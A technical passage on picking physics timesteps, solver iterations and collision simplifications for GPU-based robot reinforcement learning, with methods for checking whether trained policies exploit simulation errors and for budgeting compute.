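Most PhysX tasks need far fewer iterations. The example in *From OmniIsaacGymEnvs*, Isaac Lab's migration guide for old tasks, caps position iterations at four, with a timestep of 1/120 s. MushroomRL also uses four for the A1. Isaac Lab has no default count for all tasks because each robot or object specifies its own. By default, the scene settings only restrict that count to between 1 and 255, so a published scene configuration that leaves this range unchanged doesn't show how many iterations ran.

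### Authors often simplify contacts first

Before lengthening the timestep, a developer can reduce the number of contacts the engine computes. Rudin and colleagues kept collision shapes only for ANYmal's feet, shanks, knees and base. They also replaced the terrain's height grid with a triangle mesh, which can represent the vertical face of a stair without a very fine grid.

*MuJoCo Playground* goes further and keeps only the feet for walking policies that follow joystick commands. Other tasks with the same robots use a fuller set of shapes. Its training speeds for the Unitree Go1 on one A100 suggest how large the effect can be:

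| Go1 task | Collision shapes | Control steps per second in training |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | Feet only | 417,000 |
| Handstand | Full | 204,000 |
| Getting up after a fall | Full | 96,000 |

Walking trains 4.3 times faster than getting up, and doubling the timestep could account for at most a factor of two. Removing collision shapes should also make a large difference, because MJX-JAX spends time on every contact that could occur. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the tasks have different rewards and may have different solver settings.

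For the Franka arm with a camera, *MuJoCo Playground* turns off all collisions except those between the gripper's fingers and the cube, again for throughput. The arm's links can then pass through one another. A shorter timestep wouldn't prevent a policy from exploiting this, because the simulator no longer computes those contacts. The policy in this task had few opportunities to exploit it, because it could only move the gripper within a vertical plane, with the gripper pointing downward.

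### Hardware often sets the timing

The rate at which a real robot can accept commands often determines the control step, and the physics timestep has to fit into that step. For the LEAP Hand, a low-cost robot hand that turns a cube, *MuJoCo Playground* reduced the policy's rate from 150 Hz to 20 Hz because the hand's USB driver had irregular timing at higher rates. For a Franka arm that pushes a block using direct joint torque control, the simulation runs at a high frequency to match the arm's 200 Hz control loop.

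The control rate can also reflect the time spent on learning. The camera-based Franka task runs ten physics steps of 0.005 s per action, or 20 actions per simulated second. With fewer actions per simulated second, the network has fewer images to process. Image processing dominates the training time, so the task can run ten physics steps per action without slowing training much.

Command delays can also affect the choice of timestep. Zakka and colleagues model a motor delay by storing commands and replaying them a whole number of physics steps later. With a timestep of 0.005 s, a measured delay of 12 ms has to be rounded to 10 or 15 ms. A timestep of 0.002 s would represent it exactly, so a practitioner might choose the shorter timestep even if the longer one already simulated contacts accurately enough.

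### The reasons authors give

Choosing the coarsest stable setting is common advice. Rudin and colleagues followed it for the timestep, and MuJoCo's developers recommend it for solver iterations in MJX-JAX. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Speedup Cheat Sheet* recommends lowering solver iterations to a count that still gives acceptable fidelity. The mjlab documentation presents the timestep as a trade-off between stable physics and speed. It's hard to tell how many authors search for the limit, because most publish a single value without describing any alternatives they tried.

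Tight assembly is the main exception. Tang and colleagues chose the highest physics rate they considered practical, and the Isaac Lab version of *Factory* uses a higher iteration count to prevent overlap. Both explanations concern simulation accuracy. Exploitation by a policy is not the stated reason for any timestep or iteration count in the table.

That doesn't mean exploitation is rare. Researchers may address it elsewhere, as Tang and colleagues did by penalizing overlap in the reward. A similar penalty in mjlab's motion-imitation task discourages the humanoid's body parts from passing into one another. Researchers also have little reason to publish settings they abandoned after a robot exploited them.

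The automatic checks in these frameworks mostly detect instability. For example, mjlab checks for infinite or undefined numbers and saves the preceding states so the user can replay the failure. A policy that gains 5 mm by pushing a peg into a wall would pass this check because all its numbers are finite and defined. Stability is therefore weak evidence that the settings are fine enough for learning.

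Successful transfer to real robots is stronger evidence. In *MuJoCo Playground*, the camera-based policy trained with a timestep of 0.005 s lifted the cube in all 12 real trials. Quadruped and humanoid policies also walked on real hardware. The LEAP Hand did less well, with a median of 3.5 rotations before it failed, most often because the cube became wedged between the fingers and the palm. *MuJoCo Playground* suggests better camera coverage and more accurate collision shapes. More accurate shapes would correct the model rather than the numerical solution, and would probably slow the simulation because detailed shapes tend to produce more contacts.

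## Choosing settings within a compute budget

A user with a limited number of GPU-hours can train at the coarsest settings whose results still match a much finer simulation, then test the finished policy at the finer settings. The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove collisions that the task doesn't need.
2. Find a reference setting, fine enough that refining it further no longer changes the results.
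3. Coarsen the settings until penetration, energy or return departs from the reference, then go back to the last setting that matched.
4. Train at that setting.
5. Test the trained policy at the reference setting.

The published values in the previous section are reasonable starting points.

### Simplify collisions first

Simplifying collisions makes every physics step faster, which can offset part of the added compute of a shorter timestep. It can also fix instability that a shorter timestep would not. PhysX ignores contacts between directly connected links of a robot, but with self-collision on, the first and third links of an arm can still overlap. The solver keeps pushing them apart until the robot shakes or "explodes". NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* recommends turning off self-collision as a test. If the shaking stops, the user can turn it back on and filter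 out only the pair that overlaps.

Collisions between environments can waste even more time. NVIDIA's *Simulation Performance Guide* warns against copying the ground plane along with each robot, because every infinite plane then touches every environment. With 4,096 environments, that creates about 16.8 million plane-robot pairs instead of 4,096. Robots that start close together cause a milder version of the problem, and Rudin and colleagues found that spreading them out helped greatly.

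The remaining shapes should be as simple as the task allows. NVIDIA's *Robot Simulation Tips* recommends putting colliders only on parts that interact with the environment, and using detailed convex decompositions only where necessary, such as at the tip of an arm. According to Isaac Lab's *PhysX Simulation Performance and Tuning*, its ANYmal-C model keeps the collision shapes on the knees and feet but not on the rest of the legs. If a robot has long, thin parts, users should check the log, because PhysX may fall back to the CPU if it cannot handle their convex hulls on the GPU. Replacing such a hull with a box avoids the fallback.

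For MJX-JAX, MuJoCo's developers recommend fewer than about 32 vertices for meshes that collide with other meshes, and about 200 or fewer for meshes that collide only with simple shapes. They also list a compiler flag for matrix multiplication that can make the simulation 30% faster on NVIDIA GPUs.

In the quadruped example, halving the timestep raised the time per action from 10 ms to 17 ms. If simpler shapes halve the time for collision detection, the total falls to 15 ms. If fewer contacts also shorten each solver iteration from 0.25 ms to 0.15 ms, it falls to 11.8 ms, only 18% more than the original 10 ms. The same changes would reduce the time at the coarse settings to 7.4 ms, so halving the timestep still slows training by a factor of 1.6.

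A policy can ignore any contact that the user removes from the simulation. In a standard humanoid task, the episode ends when the robot starts to fall, so MuJoCo's developers consider full contact with the floor unnecessary. Removing floor contacts would be unsafe in a task where the robot can keep earning reward on the ground. Running some of the final test episodes with the full collision shapes would show whether the policy has learned to move the robot through the floor or its own body.

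### Find the reference setting

To compare settings, the user needs a fixed set of a few hundred starting states and a policy that makes realistic contacts, perhaps one trained briefly at coarse settings. The user then repeatedly halves the timestep while keeping the action rate fixed, and separately tries more solver iterations.

Many simulation errors shrink roughly in proportion to the timestep. When they do, the change from the latest halving roughly equals the remaining error. Suppose the deepest overlap between a peg and its socket is 4.1 mm at 120 steps per second, 2.1 mm at 240 and 1.1 mm at 480. The last halving removed 1.0 mm, so about 1.0 mm of error remains and the true overlap is about 0.1 mm. Another halving or two would still reduce the error noticeably. The integrator in *CENIC* chooses its timesteps in a similar way, by comparing one full step with two half-steps.

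The acceptable error depends on the task. *CENIC* recommends setting the accuracy slightly finer than the smallest feature of interest. For the pegs of Tang and colleagues, which had 0.5–0.6 mm of clearance, that means a few tenths of a millimetre. A robot walking over 5 cm steps can tolerate more error.

Three measurements cover most of the errors:

- **Penetration.** The deepest overlaps matter more than the average, because a policy can learn to seek them out. In MuJoCo, soft contacts leave some overlap at any setting.
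- **Energy.** Friction, damping and inelastic impacts can only remove energy, so a robot's mechanical energy should never rise by more than the work its motors and any outside pushes have done. The total has to include energy stored in springs and soft contacts.
- **Return and success rate.** These show whether the physical errors affect the task.

An undamped bouncing ball is a simple test of energy drift. *CENIC* simulates one that bounces 11 times in 10 s. The energy error falls in proportion to the timestep with a first-order method, and in proportion to the square of the timestep with a second-order method. If energy errors in a user's scene don't shrink with the timestep, they probably have another cause.

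Comparing positions is better than comparing velocities. *CENIC* simulates a ball dropped on a table with timesteps of 1 ms and 5 ms, and the positions stay close, but the velocity error spikes at impact. A bounce that happens a few milliseconds late can cause such a spike without affecting the task.

Positions can also look right for a while when the forces are wrong. In another of the paper's tests, a gripper held a wedged peg. One standard integrator produced noisy contact forces while the peg appeared secure, and the gripper later dropped it. Grasping tests should therefore record contact forces and run for the full length of an episode.

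Individual trajectories often diverge after a few contacts, so it is more useful to compare statistics over many episodes, such as the 99th percentile of penetration or the share of successful grasps.

### Coarsen the settings

When a simulated robot is unstable, NVIDIA recommends trying a smaller timestep first. If that works, the simulation often stays stable with fewer position iterations, so the user can cut them to recover speed.

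This advice is for finding the cause of a problem, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that extra TGS iterations usually take less time than extra physics steps. A shorter timestep reduces more kinds of error than extra iterations do, including late contact detection and delayed forces, so the user can tell sooner whether the problem is numerical. The user can then look for the fastest combination of timestep and iteration count that works.

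The table uses the quadruped timings with invented accuracy results. The user requires 99% of foot contacts to overlap by less than 2 mm.

| Physics steps per action | Iterations per step | Time per action, including learning | 99th percentile of overlap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (reference) | 8 | 47 ms | 1.0 mm | 91% |
| 8 | 8 | 25 ms | 1.2 mm | 91% |
| 8 | 4 | 17 ms | 1.4 mm | 90% |
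| 8 | 2 | 13 ms | 1.9 mm | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 14 ms | 3.1 mm | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 10 ms | 4.0 mm | 84% |

The best choice is eight steps with two iterations. It is 30% slower than the original four steps with four iterations, whereas halving the timestep alone would have been 70% slower. With other timings or another solver, four steps with more iterations might be the better choice, so every combination that passes is worth timing.

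Stiff motors can limit how far the timestep can grow. NVIDIA treats a position-controlled joint as a spring with the natural frequency

frequency = √(stiffness / inertia)

and advises against settings where this frequency multiplied by the timestep is much greater than 1. A joint with a stiffness of 100 N·m/rad and an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² has a frequency of 100 rad/s. The product is 1.7 at a timestep of 1/60 s and 0.5 at 0.005 s. More TGS position iterations also help.

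Leaving the motor's rotor inertia out of the model can make this limit stricter than necessary. The rotor adds inertia to the joint equal to its own inertia times the square of the gear ratio. With a 30:1 gearbox, a rotor of 0.00001 kg·m² adds 0.009 kg·m². Including this in the example lowers the product at 1/60 s from 1.7 to 1.2 without any extra physics steps. NVIDIA notes that at very high gear ratios, rotor inertia often exceeds all the other inertias in the robot, so including it also makes the model more realistic.

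Two other settings may make a shorter timestep unnecessary. If a gripper keeps sinking into an object, PhysX can solve moving contacts near the end of each pass, which favours them over other constraints. NVIDIA says this slows the simulation measurably, but that a shorter timestep takes considerably more compute. If the robot becomes unstable only early in training, when its actions are erratic, capping joint speed can help. NVIDIA suggests 200–300 degrees per second for rotating joints, although a fast-running robot may need more.

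Where available, an adaptive timestep can avoid much of the trade-off. In the dish-rack scene described earlier, *CENIC* with error control removed the visible errors at 342% of real time, about 16 times faster than with a fixed timestep. That test ran a single scene on a CPU. Thousands of robots on a GPU would probably benefit less, because at any moment some are likely to need small steps.

### The refinement test

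The refinement test checks whether a trained policy still succeeds at the reference setting. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends replaying a sample of accepted trajectories with a smaller timestep, tighter tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discarding behaviours that then fail. It advises doing this before producing a large dataset, because an unnoticed error can end up in thousands of examples.

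Running the test for a thousand 20-second episodes at 50 actions per second takes a million control steps. Rudin and colleagues trained on about 147 million, so the test would take only a few percent of the training time, even with physics several times slower.

**Choosing episodes.** A random sample of successes gives an unbiased estimate of how many survive. Adding the episodes with the highest return, fastest completion, deepest overlap and largest unexplained energy gain helps find exploits, which are most likely to appear there. Ordinary episodes are useful as a control. Zhou and colleagues applied a brief limit on separation speed to 133 episodes without contact artifacts, and no outcome changed, which showed that the limit wasn't disturbing normal behaviour.

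Automatic flags can narrow the search for artifacts, but someone still has to watch the episodes. Zhou and colleagues flagged objects that, after a contact, moved more than 1.5 times as fast as free fall could explain. On the task of placing a can in a basket, reviewers judged 37 of 40 flagged events implausible. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were real artifacts.

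The first replay of the recorded actions should use the original settings, to confirm that it reproduces the episode. A replay that starts from a saved state partway through may not match the original. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PhysX runs restored during contact drifted from the originals by millimetres to centimetres. They therefore rebuilt each scene from its random seed and applied the recorded motor commands from the first step. They also had to restore the gripper opening that the policy had commanded, because the benchmark's success check used it. Without it, only 7 of 12 replays of a bowl-stacking task had the right outcome.

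The user can then replay the same actions with finer physics to check whether that exact motion still works. Switching to the finer settings just before the suspicious contact keeps the replay identical to the recording up to that point. If the change applies from the start, a failure is hard to interpret, because the replay soon leaves the recorded path and the robot can't correct for it. When Zhou and colleagues changed one collision threshold, replays diverged after 3,499 to 5,322 physics steps. In one of those episodes the artifact came near step 11,000, long after the replay had diverged.

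A closed-loop rerun is the better test of whether the policy can still do the task, because the policy receives new observations and can correct small differences. The user should rerun it at both the training and reference settings, from the same starting states and with exploration noise turned off.

The rerun at the training settings is necessary because outcomes vary even when the physics stays the same. In 21 failed episodes, Zhou and colleagues handed control to a policy one second before the first artifact. With unchanged physics, 10 episodes succeeded because the policy chose different actions. With a cap on the object's speed, 15 succeeded, but the difference was not statistically significant.

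Small samples can also mislead. The same policy succeeded in 20, 23 and 24 of 30 episodes in three repetitions with identical physics. With more solver iterations, it succeeded in 87% of 60 episodes, compared with 74% of those 90, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 1,000 episodes per setting and a success rate near 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of four points is unlikely to be due to chance.

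When the timestep drops from 0.005 s in training to 0.00125 s in the reference simulation, the decimation has to rise from 4 to 16 to keep the control interval at 0.02 s. Other quantities that the program counts in physics steps, such as motor delays, also have to be multiplied by four.

Motor code outside the physics engine should keep running at its old rate. For example, the program should still call ANYmal's motor network every 0.005 s and hold its output for four of the shorter steps. Contact stiffness should also stay the same. NVIDIA points out that Isaac Sim's physics rate is separate from its rendering rate, and that lowering the rendering rate doesn't add physics steps. A user who changes only the rendering rate could pass the test without having shortened the physics timestep.

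**Interpreting a drop in success.** A policy that exploits the simulator should fail mainly when the physics becomes more accurate. A brittle policy also fails after other small changes. The test therefore needs one more condition: the training settings with slightly different friction and starting positions. These success rates are illustrative:

| Training settings | Training settings, slightly perturbed | Reference settings | Likely explanation |
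|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 90% | 89% | Little dependence on numerical error |
| 92% | 90% | 55% | Exploitation |
| 92% | 60% | 58% | Brittleness |

Recordings can help show whether a policy exploits the simulator, is brittle, or both. Exploitation is more likely if the successes lost at finer settings had unusually deep overlap or energy gains when the policy earned the reward, and if the success rate keeps falling as the timestep shrinks. Failures spread across many kinds of contact suggest brittleness, which a short period of training at the finer settings may fix.

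The physics engine causes some drops in performance. Zhou and colleagues traced a false contact that ejected objects faster with more solver iterations, so a policy that does not exploit simulator errors could still fail at the higher iteration count. A successful test also cannot reveal errors in the robot model or reward, which are the same at both settings.

### Three ways to spend the budget

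Once a team has a reference setting and a test, it can train with fine physics throughout, train with coarse physics and check each policy, or start training with coarse physics and finish with fine physics.

Suppose a project needs 20 training runs, mostly to adjust the reward. Each takes 10 GPU-hours with coarse physics or 17 with fine physics. A refinement test takes another 0.5 GPU-hours per run. Fine-tuning, which continues training a coarse policy with fine physics, needs a fifth as many samples as a full run, so it takes 3.4 GPU-hours. If no exploit appears, the project fine-tunes only its three best policies.

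If a test finds an exploit after five runs, a team that relies only on checks repeats everything with fine physics. A team that uses fine-tuning tries it first and, if it works, adds it to each of the 15 remaining runs.

| Plan | GPU-hours without an exploit | GPU-hours with an exploit found after five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine throughout | 350 | 350 |
| Coarse with fine checks | 210 | 403 |
| Coarse, then fine-tuning that removes the exploit | 222 | 265 |
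| Coarse, then fine-tuning that fails to remove it | 222 | 406 |

Coarse training with checks saves 140 GPU-hours if there is no exploit and loses about 53 if there is one. The probability at which the two plans break even follows from a short calculation. Let s be the slowdown from fine physics, p the probability of an exploit, and w the share of the coarse runs that the team has completed when it finds the exploit. Measured in units of the whole project's coarse training time, and leaving out the tests:

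fine throughout = s

coarse with checks = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (w + s)

The two are equal when

p = (s − 1) / (s − 1 + w)

Above this probability, fine physics throughout is cheaper.

| Slowdown from fine physics | Break-even if found after a quarter of the runs | Break-even if found after the last run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 26% | 8% |
| 1.7 | 74% | 41% |
| 3.1 | 89% | 68% |

In the camera-based cart task from *MuJoCo Playground*, doubling the physics slows training by at most a factor of 1.09, so even a modest risk of an exploit justifies training with fine physics throughout. For the quadruped, where the slowdown is 1.7, coarse training uses less compute unless an exploit is likely. Testing only at the end, instead of early in training, lowers the break-even probability of an exploit from 74% to 41%.

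The formula assumes that the test catches the exploit. If the team discovers it only on a real robot, the lost hardware time also counts. With a slowdown of 1.7 and a total loss equivalent to twice the coarse training time, using fine physics throughout becomes the better choice once the probability of an exploit exceeds 26%. No published figure gives this probability for a new task, but it should be higher for tight fits, thin walls and heavy loads on light parts.

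Fine-tuning adds only 12 GPU-hours if there is no exploit. If fine-tuning has a 50% chance of removing an exploit, this plan uses less compute on average than coarse training with checks once the probability of an exploit exceeds about 15%. Even if an exploit is certain, the plan uses less compute on average than fine physics throughout, as long as fine-tuning works at least about 40% of the time.

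Whether fine-tuning works probably depends on how much the policy's behaviour must change to stop relying on simulation errors. A policy that lands slightly too hard may need only a small correction, but one that pushes a peg through a wall may never have learned to align it, and fine-tuning it could be worse than training from scratch. Any fine-tuned policy therefore needs another refinement test.

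For projects that generate demonstrations for other models, the Physical Intelligence Team considers frame rate a poor measure of the compute required. It recommends counting only trajectories that pass the quality checks, and weighing the compute they take against how much they improve the policy. Suppose coarse physics produces 1,000 successful trajectories per GPU-hour, of which half survive refinement, while fine physics produces 588, of which 95% survive. Fine physics then yields more usable trajectories per GPU-hour (559 versus 500), even though it runs 1.7 times slower.

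### When to change the settings

The settings are probably too coarse if:

- halving the timestep changes the success rate by more than repeated tests at the same setting do;
- the robot gains more energy than its motors supply;
- overlaps approach the size of the parts' clearance or wall thickness;
- return rises suddenly during training, and recordings show objects jumping, sticking or passing through one another;
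- a held object vibrates or creeps, and finer physics stops it;
- a stiff joint's natural frequency multiplied by the timestep is well above 1.

Finer settings are probably wasting compute if:

- penetration, energy and success stay the same after another halving;
- MuJoCo's solver already converges before it reaches the iteration limit;
- the remaining overlap comes from MuJoCo's soft contacts;
- an object still shoots out of a contact at the finer setting, which suggests overlapping shapes or a collision detection fault;
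- policies from coarse and fine training score equally well at the reference setting;
- the policy passes the refinement test but still fails on the real robot, where better measurements of friction, motors or delays would probably help more.
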